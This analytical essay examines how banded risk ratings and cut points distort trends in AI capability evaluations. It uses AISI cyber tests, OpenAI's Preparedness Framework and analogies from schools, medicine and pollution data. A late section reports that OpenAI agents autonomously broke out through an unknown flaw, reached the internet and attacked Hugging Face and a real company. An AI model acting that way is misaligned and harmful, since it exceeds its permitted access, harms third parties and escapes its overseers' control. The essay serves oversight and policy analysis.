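AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can finish 80% of the time, and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. This cap understates what the models can do, but it keeps the trend visible. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview always solved all six.

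Before those two models, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have slightly more than doubled between the releases of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI gave both models the same label.

Capability can also change between checkpoints that share a model's name. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack. The earlier one finished 3 of 10 attempts and the later one 6 of 10. That difference could be chance, but the later checkpoint also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. A scheme that labels each named model only once would not record such a change.

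### Counting the models above a cut point

A regulator might track risk by the share of new models rated High or above. Growth in that share can speed up or slow down even when the models improve at a steady rate.

The effect comes from the shape of the distribution. If scores are normally distributed, many models are near the average and few are far from it. As the average rises, the number of models that cross a cut point depends on how many were just below it. The table shows what happens when every model improves by a quarter of a standard deviation.

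| Average before the rise | Share above before | Share above after | Gain | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the cut | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7 points | 76% |
| 1 below | 15.9% | 22.7% | 6.8 points | 43% |
| At the cut | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 points | 20% |
| 1 above | 84.1% | 89.4% | 5.3 points | 6% |
| 2 above | 97.7% | 98.8% | 1.1 points | 1% |

The same improvement could be reported as a 76% increase in dangerous models or as a rise of barely one percentage point. Percentage growth exaggerates change when few models are above the threshold, and percentage points exaggerate it when the average score is near the threshold.

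When the average rises steadily over several years, the share above a cut follows an S-shaped curve. If the average starts two standard deviations below the cut and rises by half a standard deviation a year, the share goes from 2% to 7%, 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84%, 93% and 98%. Progress would seem to be accelerating in the third year and slowing in the seventh. If a new law had recently passed, an observer might credit it for the slowdown.

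#### Gaps between groups

The distortion is worse when someone compares two groups. Imagine closed models, which only their developers can run, score half a standard deviation higher on average than open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Over a year both groups improve by half a standard deviation, so the gap doesn't change. Two regulators use the same scores but different cut points.

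| Cut point | Time | Closed models above | Open models above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Start | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 points |
| High | A year later | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.0 points |
| Low | Start | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |
| Low | A year later | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 points |

Both regulators have done the arithmetic correctly, but open models seem to be falling behind with the high cut point and catching up with the low one.

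The gap between two groups' shares above a cut point can even widen while the gap between their average scores narrows. Suppose closed models start, on average, one standard deviation below the cut point and gain 0.5, while open models start two below and gain 0.7. The gap in averages shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 standard deviations. But the share of closed models above the cut point rises from 16% to 31%, while the share of open models rises from 2% to 10%, so the gap in shares grows from 14 points to 21.

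American states had the same problem when they reported the share of pupils who were "proficient" and used it to compare groups. Paul Holland wrote about gaps between score distributions in 2002, and Andrew Ho wrote about the limits of proficiency rates in 2008. For schools as for AI models, only changes that cross the cut point affect the result. A pupil who moves from just below the cut point to just above it changes the proficiency rate, while one who makes a much larger gain far below it does not.

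Readers who know only the share of models above the cut can partly undo the distortion. If scores follow a normal curve, a share of 2.3% means the average is two standard deviations below the cut, and 4.0% means it is 1.75 below. The difference is the true gain of 0.25 standard deviations. This conversion fails if the spread of scores changes. If the average starts two standard deviations below the cut and stays there while the spread grows by a quarter, the share above the cut rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. That rise would still matter for a hazard that depends on the most capable models.

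AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* instead measures the gap between open and closed models in months. It matches each open model with the closed models that perform about as well and compares their release dates. By this measure, the lag fell from between 6 and 10 months in most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in 2026.

Counting completions of AISI's 32-step attack gives the opposite trend. Before April 2026, no open or closed model had finished the attack, so the count showed no gap. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then finished it, while GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models in AISI's comparison, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. The lag in months describes how quickly open models reached a level that closed models had already passed, while the count reflects a recent jump that open models had not yet matched. AISI warns that its lag doesn't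 predict whether open models will match this jump as quickly.

### Averages that change when cases move

The average score within each band can also mislead, because the set of cases in each band changes. Some readers will still use these averages to try to avoid the problems of counting.

In the worked series, the four Moderate models average 35.3 and the two High models average 65.5. If the scheme's owner lowers the start of High from 50 to 45, model 4, with its score of 48, moves into High. The Moderate average falls to 31 and the High average to 59.7. Models in both bands appear to have become less capable, though none changed and the average for all seven is still 50.4.

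This is stage migration, and it occurs whenever the case that moves lies between the two averages. Let the lower band have *n* models with an average of *m*, and the upper band *k* models with an average of *M*. If a model with a score of *x* moves from the lower band to the upper, the new averages are:

$$m-\frac{x-m}{n-1}\quad\text{and}\quad M-\frac{M-x}{k+1}$$

Model 4 had one of the highest scores in Moderate, so moving it out lowers that band's average. It also lowers the average in High, where it now has the lowest score. The effect is largest when bands contain few models, as they do in AI schemes.

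Alvan Feinstein and colleagues described the effect in lung cancer in 1985. Newer scans found small tumours elsewhere in the body that older methods would have missed, so doctors assigned some patients to a later stage. These patients were sicker than most in the early stage and healthier than most in the late one. Survival therefore improved in each stage without anyone living longer. Doctors often call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

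Someone who judges safeguards by incident rates could make the same mistake. Suppose models 1 to 6 of the worked series cause 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 and 20 incidents. The Moderate models average 3 incidents each and the High models 15. With the lower cut point, the averages fall to 2 and 12. A developer could announce that incidents per model had fallen by a third in the Moderate band and a fifth in the High band, although the total was 42 both times.

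Both averages can fall even if the cut point stays the same. If a developer starts to place models in High whenever it can't rule out the capability, borderline models will move up and both averages will probably fall. A real increase in capability can have the same effect. If further training raised model 4 from 48 to 52 and nothing else changed, the model would enter High under the original scheme, and the Moderate average would drop to 31 and the High average to 61.

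The average over all cases is a simple check, since moving cases between bands can't affect it. If every band's average falls but the overall average doesn't, some cases have changed bands.

### Changes to the scale itself

In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cutoff for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of American adults classified as having the condition from about a third to nearly half, without any change in their blood pressure. Many people's readings are near the middle of the range, so a modest change in a cutoff there reclassifies many of them. On a normal curve, lowering a cutoff from half a standard deviation above the average to the average raises the share above it from 31% to 50%.

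Demand for treatment rose much less than the number of diagnoses, because the guideline recommended changes in diet and exercise rather than drugs for most newly diagnosed people. The new threshold had a medical justification, since it drew attention to risk at lower pressures. But anyone studying the trend in high blood pressure has to apply one definition to every year, which is easy because doctors record the actual readings.

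OpenAI reduced its scale to High and Critical in April 2025. With Low and Medium gone, a model can improve from trivial capability to nearly High without any change in its label. The self-improvement ratings now work this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had no "plausible chance" of reaching High, but the label doesn't show this.

The same update changed which models could appear in the record. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". A chart of released models with a High rating would therefore have to start at zero. Under the new rule, OpenAI can release such models with sufficient safeguards, so part of the later rise in High-rated releases comes from the rule change. The two scales also differ in meaning, since the old rule was about the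 risk a model presented and the new levels describe its capability.

Other parts of the record ended when OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion under the framework and dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models, according to Goldman and Kahn. One safety researcher they interviewed thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the company's terms of service, partly because it is hard to measure before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk less priority just as their systems approach it. Whichever view is right, outsiders lost the later values they would need to see a trend.

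#### When the test changes

Replacing test tasks with harder or easier ones changes how capable a model must be to reach a cut point, even if the cut point's number stays the same. In the worked series, replacing 20 tasks that all seven models solve with 20 that none can solve would lower every score by 20. Model 5 would fall from High to Moderate, and no model would be Critical.

In July 2025 OpenAI removed hacking problems that had become trivial, and it has since added scenarios to its cyber range several times. These changes keep the tests informative about new models but make those models harder to compare with older ones.

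OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a pass rate of 47%, or 7 of 15 scenarios, but lists no result for four of the 15. Restricting the comparison to the 11 scenarios with a result for every model changes the trend.

| Model | Published pass rate, 15 scenarios | Pass rate on the 11 shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 91% |
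| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 100% |

On the shared scenarios, the decline from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 disappears, and the total gain shrinks from 46 points to 36. Neither column shows the true trend, because the shared scenarios are easier on the whole, so the last model has reached their ceiling, and the full set counts missing results as failures. The comparison is possible only because OpenAI published each scenario's result as well as the total.

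### Jumps that come from the scoring

A trend can also contain a false jump before anyone sorts the scores into bands. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct result, so their scores can rise sharply while the underlying skills improve gradually.

If a task requires a model to get ten steps right, and the model succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. Accuracy of 0.8 per step gives a completion rate of 11%, 0.9 gives 35% and 0.95 gives 60%. The table follows a model whose mistakes halve with each generation.

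| Mistakes per step | Completes a 10-step task | Completes a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 3% |
| 5% | 60% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 67% |

Results on the longer task stay near zero for three generations and then climb quickly. Bands exaggerate this pattern. With the cut points of the worked series, the 32-step results would be Low for the first four generations, then Moderate and High. Someone who saw only the labels would see no progress across those first four generations, even though the mistake rate fell from 40% to 5%.

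#### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to *emergent abilities* of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines these as capabilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once a model's size or training compute passes a certain point. On a typical chart, performance stays at the level of random guessing and then rises steeply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests of today's models give little warning about what the next models will be able to do.

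Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. When they scored the same outputs with smoother measures, such as the probability that a model gave to each correct token, most of the jumps became gradual curves. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that a score of the form *x*<sup>*n*</sup> can look like a sudden leap, particularly if a chart includes only a few models. A reader can't tell a steep curve from a step when the points are far apart.

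*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real. Later researchers have looked for jumps that still appear under smoother scoring.

One candidate comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which tracks models' scores on two large sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy scores each answer 1 or 0. The study also uses two continuous scores, the probability the model assigns to the right answer and the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. With four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly gets a Brier score of 0.75, and one that is certain of the right answer gets 0. All three scores began to improve only when the *pre-training loss*, a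 measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything. But a tipping point can be a bend in a curve, after which performance improves gradually, rather than a sudden jump. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat part would still miss it. The result is also relevant to OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on perplexity, because log-perplexity is the same kind of loss. If abilities appear at particular levels of loss, a cut point on perplexity is easier to justify. However, the study establishes this only for exam questions, not for cyberattacks.

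*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that copies of the same small model, trained from different random starting points, can end up in two separate clusters. In one experiment, the models had to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, and only some learned to do it. The clusters remained when the researchers also measured each model's worst error on any single token, which varies continuously, to check that exact-match scoring had not created the split.

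A developer that can afford to train only one large model could see a jump in ability even when the average over many training runs rises smoothly. If 10% of runs gain the ability at one size and 60% at the next, each single run still either has the ability or lacks it. The jump would be real for that developer's model, but the developer could have predicted it only as a probability.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions* describes abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words that small models produce. These changes are a weaker guide to risk, because word statistics are very different from the ability to do harm.

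#### Whether partial success matters

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a yes-or-no score but rises smoothly on a finer one. For severity bands, the answer depends on how much partial success matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends on what a score means for actual mastery of a task as well as on the score's mathematical form.

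Some harms are all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack needs ten steps and any failure ends it, the completion rate is what matters to the victim, and a steep rise from 11% to 35% to 60% is a real rise in danger. This is true even though smoother scoring shows that better measurement could have predicted the jump.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 scored much higher on separate skills than on long scenarios that combine them. It succeeded 98% of the time in simulated network attacks, 92% in finding and exploiting flaws and 54% in evading defences, but averaged 26% on the long scenarios. Bands based on the separate skills would make the model look much more dangerous than bands based on the long scenarios.

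OpenAI has built this reasoning into one of its biology tests, which asks a model to pick out the one protein in a group of five that binds to its target. OpenAI sets the level of concern for this single step at 50% correct, because errors compound across the whole chain of steps in biological work and it expects a real shift in capability only once the success rate at each step is fairly high.

Still, real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. If all 32 steps of AISI's attack were equally difficult, a model that averaged 16 steps, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would succeed at about 95% of the steps it attempted and finish the whole attack in 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts. A model with a 22% chance of finishing would do that badly 9% of the time, so the result could be luck, but it would also be expected if a few steps are much harder than the rest. A model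 that can do every step except one hard one can go from never finishing to usually finishing when it learns that step, and its average accuracy beforehand would do little to predict the change.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same attack by nine milestones. These show where models get stuck, and so which single improvement would matter most. They also count partial progress that an attacker may be able to use. Criminals working with a model can take over where it fails, so a model that reliably completes the first 20 steps is already valuable to them.

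Attackers can also retry failed steps. At 80% accuracy per step, a model completes a ten-step attack 11% of the time. If it notices each failure and can repeat that step once, its accuracy per step rises to 96% and its completion rate to 66%. Safeguards have the opposite effect. At 95% accuracy per step, a barrier that cuts the success rate of a single step to 10% reduces the completion rate from 60% to 6%. The same model can therefore be in Low or High depending on whether the test allows a second try, and a trend that spans a change in that rule will contain a jump caused by the rule change rather than by the models.

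## How bands affect those who read them and those who are rated

A careful reader who has the scores could undo most of the distortions in the worked series, but few people look past the label. Experiments show that a label changes how people judge the cases it covers. Labels also matter to the people who assign them or have to act on them, because a result on one side of a cut point can have far worse consequences for them than a result on the other.

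### What labels do to readers' estimates

Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. For one group, the four shorter lines were labeled A and the four longer ones B. Control groups saw the lines with no letters, or with letters assigned at random. The first group estimated a bigger gap between the longest A line and the shortest B line than the control groups did, but did not judge lines with the same letter to be more alike.

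A later reanalysis found that the letters affected all eight lines, not only the two beside the boundary. *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives the averages.

| | Four shorter lines | Four longer lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual length | 17.48 cm | 21.23 cm | 3.75 cm |
| Estimates by the control groups | 17.76 cm | 22.20 cm | 4.44 cm |
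| Estimates with A and B | 17.29 cm | 22.63 cm | 5.34 cm |

The letters widened the gap between the two groups of lines by 0.9 cm, or 20%. The effect was small by another measure. The group a line belonged to accounted for 80% of the variance in the estimates made with letters, compared with 75% in the control groups' estimates and 76% in the true lengths.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, a replication with Belgians and Americans, offers a possible reason. Participants estimated lengths in inches or centimetres, and the labels had a stronger effect on those who had to use the unit they did not know well. People seem to rely more on a category when they are unsure of the quantity. Few readers know how to interpret a score of 79 out of 100 attack tasks, so they may rely heavily on the word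 High. However, none of these experiments tested ratings of AI models.

Krueger and Clement's own experiment is closer to rating on a severity scale, because it used many categories and relied on memory. They asked 177 students to estimate the average high and low temperatures on 48 dates in Providence, Rhode Island. The dates included pairs eight days apart, some within one month and others on either side of a month boundary. In the actual records for these dates, temperature happened to change less across the boundaries than within the months. Yet 85% of the students estimated larger changes across the boundaries, so the estimates rose and fell in steps through the year.

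In the experiment, 97% of students overestimated the change between months during the warming half of the year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recorded change between those dates happened to be close to zero, so almost anyone who expected spring to get warmer would have overestimated it. The comparison between the two kinds of pair is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that coincidence.

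Krueger and Clement then asked another 188 students to estimate temperatures for dates three days apart in March, April and May. The students underestimated how much temperatures rose within each month, which was enough to explain the jumps in estimates between months. A reader who guesses that every model in the High band scores about 65 similarly underestimates the differences within that band.

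Labels can also affect people's choices. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group that studied risk communication, tested coloured risk matrices in two randomised studies. Participants chose between reductions in risk or stated how much they would pay for them, and they were biased towards reductions that moved a risk into a cell of another colour. On the scale of the worked series, an official with this bias would rather cut a risk from 81 to 79 than from 79 to 51, because only the first cut changes the label.

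Highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias, so giving the matrix to experts would not remove it. The Winton Centre recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. It also tested cells split between two colours, which make the border between ratings less abrupt.

### Hurricane categories and the hazard they leave out

American forecasters use the Saffir-Simpson scale to sort hurricanes by their highest sustained wind speed. Category 1 starts at 74 miles per hour and Category 5 at 157. Water kills far more people than wind. Edward Rappaport of the US National Hurricane Center attributed about 90% of direct deaths from Atlantic storms in the United States between 1963 and 2012 to water, mainly storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) and flooding from rain.

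Storms can rank differently by wind than by surge. Hurricane Camille hit Mississippi in 1969 as a Category 5 storm with a surge of about 24 feet. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 when it arrived in 2005, but it was much larger, and its surge there reached about 28 feet. A Camille survivor who compared only the categories would have expected Katrina to be less dangerous.

Robert Meyer and colleagues telephoned coastal residents as hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012. Residents tended to think wind was the greatest threat, when it was actually water, and they had prepared for a short windstorm rather than a flood. This fits the idea that a hurricane's category draws attention to wind, but the survey couldn't show that the category caused the mistake, because people may fear wind for other reasons. To test whether it did, researchers would have to give similar people the same forecast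 with and without a category.

Forecasters have responded by reporting the hazards separately. The National Hurricane Center removed surge figures from the hurricane scale in 2010, because storms in the same category can produce very different surges, and the National Weather Service has issued separate surge warnings since 2017. OpenAI's separate ratings for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement avoid some of the same confusion. But a cybersecurity rating covers only what a model can do, and a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how likely the model is to do it unprompted.

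### Measured bunching

When a cut point has consequences, the people who produce the measurements may nudge them across it. Researchers look for this by estimating how many results would lie near the cut point if it had no consequences, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the results further away. More results than expected on one side of the cut point and a matching shortage on the other suggest that someone has moved results.

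#### Hunger just below the crisis line

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) grades hunger in areas about the size of a district, from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (famine). An area enters phase 3, or "crisis", when at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. Areas in crisis need urgent action, and donors use the system to direct about $6 billion of aid a year. Analysts from governments, UN agencies and charities agree on the percentages in closed meetings after weighing several measures of hunger that often conflict.

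*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) found that these groups understated hunger across 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, although many donors had suspected them of exaggerating it to attract money. Most groups round their estimates to the nearest 5%, so the researchers counted the areas at each 5% step and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out each step near the cut point in turn.

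| People in crisis or worse | Areas reported, compared with the smooth curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15% roughly equals the shortage at the next three steps. A surplus of 46% means that nearly a third of the areas reported at 15% (46 of every 146) are surplus. The paper's discussion suggests that 46% of all areas in phase 2 probably belong in phase 3, but that does not follow from this result.

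The researchers checked several innocent explanations. Rounding may explain a peak at 50%, but the excess below 20% also appeared in unrounded data. Changing the shape of the curve or the steps left out made little difference. The excess did not appear in a combination of the hunger measures weighted to predict the groups' decisions, so it probably did not come from the underlying data. Expected food aid was harder to rule out. A group might lower its estimate because help was on the way, but the researchers had enough data to test this only in Afghanistan, where they found a weak link.

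This pattern can arise without anyone falsifying anything. Groups undercounted more when the measures disagreed, perhaps because they feared being accused of raising false alarms. They showed no sign of undercounting at phase 4 and above, where the guidance is more straightforward. This suggests that in an AI scheme, results can drift to one side of a cut point most easily when definitions are vague and tests conflict.

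Bunching also accounted for only a small part of the error. In the 1,849 assessments for which the researchers had the underlying measures, the groups counted 226.9 million people in crisis or worse, while a simple average of the measures implied 293.1 million. The researchers roughly estimate that shifts around the 20% line account for about 6.5% of this gap. The average is also imperfect, because a measure that works in one country can be misleading in another. But a bunching test would have missed nearly all of the gap, so a smooth distribution around a cut point does not prove that the measurements are sound.

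#### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

China's government counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if a city's self-reported air pollution index was 100 or lower, and it used the number of these days to evaluate local officials. From 2003, a city needed blue-sky days for at least 80% of the year to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85%.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested whether the distribution of daily readings from 2001 to 2010 broke at the cut point of 100. Reported levels of PM10 (small airborne particles) had such a break in about half of the cities. The break suggests false reporting, because real efforts to clean the air are unlikely to produce one. A city that closed factories when it expected a bad day would have more readings below 100, but pollution also depends on weather and traffic, which no city can control precisely enough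 to land at 99 instead of 101. Ghanem and Zhang also found that suspicious readings tended to appear on days when they were hardest to detect, which cleaner air would not explain.

Other evidence supports this. In a group of large cities, the break at 100 grew after the award began to depend on blue-sky days. Researchers who later studied 123 cities found that the cities had underreported pollution before the government installed automatic monitors, which made the readings much harder to alter.

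*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates how many days cities had altered. It treats the suspect readings near the cut point as unknown and infers them from the rest of the distribution. For Beijing, it estimates that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days reported each year came from manipulation, which would be 10 to 42 days in a year with 250 reported blue-sky days. The method assumes a shape for the distribution, so it is less direct than a comparison with independent monitors would be.

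#### Exam scores at the pass mark

New York's Regents exams, which students need to pass to graduate from high school, include essays and other answers that require a marker's judgement. For years, teachers marked papers from their own schools, and state rules required them to re-mark some papers that scored just below the pass mark of 65. Thomas Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores and found far fewer scores than the curve predicted just below the pass mark, and more at or just above it. They estimated that teachers had raised about 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

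Two reforms helped separate manipulation from other causes. The excess shrank after the state banned the second marking in 2011, and it disappeared in New York City once teachers no longer marked papers from their own schools. Changing the markers would not have removed an excess caused by the exam's design or the students' ability. The researchers found no sign that teachers were responding to pressure to improve their schools' ratings. Teachers probably wanted to help students who had narrowly failed.

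Raising a student's score increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced their chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points. Some students who had nearly failed were better off with a diploma, while others might have learned more by repeating the material.

### Whether AI scores bunch

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI evaluation results bunch just below cut points. Developers have obvious reasons to prefer a result below a cut point with burdensome consequences, but that doesn't show that bunching occurs. Testing for it would be difficult because most ratings depend on verbal thresholds, which have no numerical scale on which results could cluster. Where numerical cut points exist, companies use different tests and revise them often.

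There are also too few models to detect manipulation reliably. Suppose a tenth of models would score in the five points below a cut point without manipulation, and manipulation raised this number by 46%, as in the hunger data. A researcher would need about 300 models with comparable scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess at the usual 5% significance level. The hunger study had more than 9,000 assessments.

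OpenAI's cyber ratings show that a short run of models reveals little about whether a developer is trying to stay below a threshold. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and expected its models to cross the threshold soon. It described GPT-5.2-Codex similarly. Two ratings just below the threshold could result from an effort to avoid High, but steady progress would produce the same sequence. OpenAI then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it was, which a company determined to avoid that rating would not have done.

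A well-meant rule for repeating tests could create bunching, as New York's second marking did. Suppose a developer distrusts narrow High results, so it repeats the 100-task test whenever a model scores 50 to 54 and reports the new score if it is below 50. If models' true success rates were spread evenly, more than a third of the models that first scored 50 to 54 would end up in Moderate, and the number of reported scores between 45 and 49 would rise by about 22%. Every reported score would come from a real test. To avoid the bunching, the developer would have to repeat the test for narrow results on both sides of the line.

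### How a costly response affects the rating

Scientists who set volcano alert levels have to interpret earthquakes, gas and ground movement while knowing what a higher level could do to people nearby. Carina Fearnley interviewed staff at five US volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009 and found that decisions to change the level depended on negotiation over social and environmental risks as well as on the state of the volcano.

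In May 1982, after earthquakes and ground uplift near Mammoth Lakes, California, the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of the three levels it then used. No eruption followed, and many residents blamed the notice for a fall in tourism and house prices. A scientist who remembers such a case may wait for stronger evidence before issuing another notice.

Scientists can reasonably weigh the consequences of a false alarm, but the cost rule for setting cut points already accounts for them when someone chooses the cut point. If scientists count them again each time they interpret the data, the real cut point rises without any announcement, and the public can't tell whether a low level means that the volcano is quiet or that the observatory is reluctant to raise the level. AI companies face a similar temptation, but they pay for the response themselves.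 They can also change the rating indirectly, by changing what the label requires.

#### Which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The law prohibits developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply with it. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for models rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had treated this model as High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

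OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model.

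The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives some support to both sides. Like the Midas Project, it lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity. But a footnote warns that the safeguards might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, because the framework's text was unclear. The commentary covers the 2025 framework as first published, before any model had reached High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse GPT-5.3-Codex. Still, OpenAI had months to resolve the ambiguity and did so only in the report on the first model that the rule could have affected.

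OpenAI's interpretation also makes the duty harder to check. Long-range autonomy was one of the framework's "research categories", which, unlike cybersecurity, have no High and Critical ratings. According to the same commentary, OpenAI's promise to publish test results covered only its main risk categories. An outsider could therefore know that a model was rated High in cybersecurity but not whether it needed safeguards against misalignment.

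The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) that this clearly amounted to long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

#### Whether a model had already reached Critical

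Several experts told Nolan OpenAI's models seemed to have crossed the Critical threshold too. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released took part in the break-in. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then attacked a real company. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it did not, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked.

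Johnson also believed that the models were Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but he saw that this could be disputed because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels". The models might not have exploited the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold and promised a technical report instead.

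OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from 3 September, calls GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach Critical. Astra was not involved in the July incident, so OpenAI evidently did not rate the unreleased model that was involved as Critical. That decision may have been correct, since one successful attack is weaker evidence than a full set of tests. But a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt the model's development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and readers can't tell how much the prospect of a halt influenced the decision.

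#### The clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced this clause in 2025, it promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

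If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, so responding brings a smaller benefit. Under the cost rule, if that benefit fell from $950 million to $450 million and a needless response still cost $50 million, the cut point would rise from 5% to 10%.

The objection to the clause is that it makes a developer's duties depend on its least careful competitor. A promise to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards doesn't require much. The commentary on the framework supports the clause, partly because OpenAI would have to publish information that backs any claim to be safer than its rival. But it expresses doubt that the company will keep its promise. The requirement to announce an adjustment is the most useful part for outsiders because it lets them check whether the company followed its own procedure.

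### Rules that changed as models approached them

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was doing so now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. In its own statement of 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, a milder word than "rewrite". According to Constantin, OpenAI had dissolved in July the preparedness team responsible for the framework, and it planned to involve outside organisations in the revision.

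Before the new document appeared, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also expects staff to pause the activity if they receive an alert about a serious security violation and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI had rated at least ten models or versions High in cybersecurity, so a rule that starts at Sol in effect adds a cut point inside that band.

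OpenAI released Astra, a model in the top band, to customers on 3 September, before it had finished writing down its new practices. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. It wanted developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training of this kind.

That order of events is a weakness, but OpenAI had already accepted delays by pausing training and restricting work on Astra. In November, OpenAI reported that it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

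Anthropic changed its commitments in the other direction. Under its earlier policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge in version 3 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one, but the pledge arguably mattered most when competitors were close behind and the company had a lot to lose by pausing.

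#### New knowledge or an inconvenient cut point

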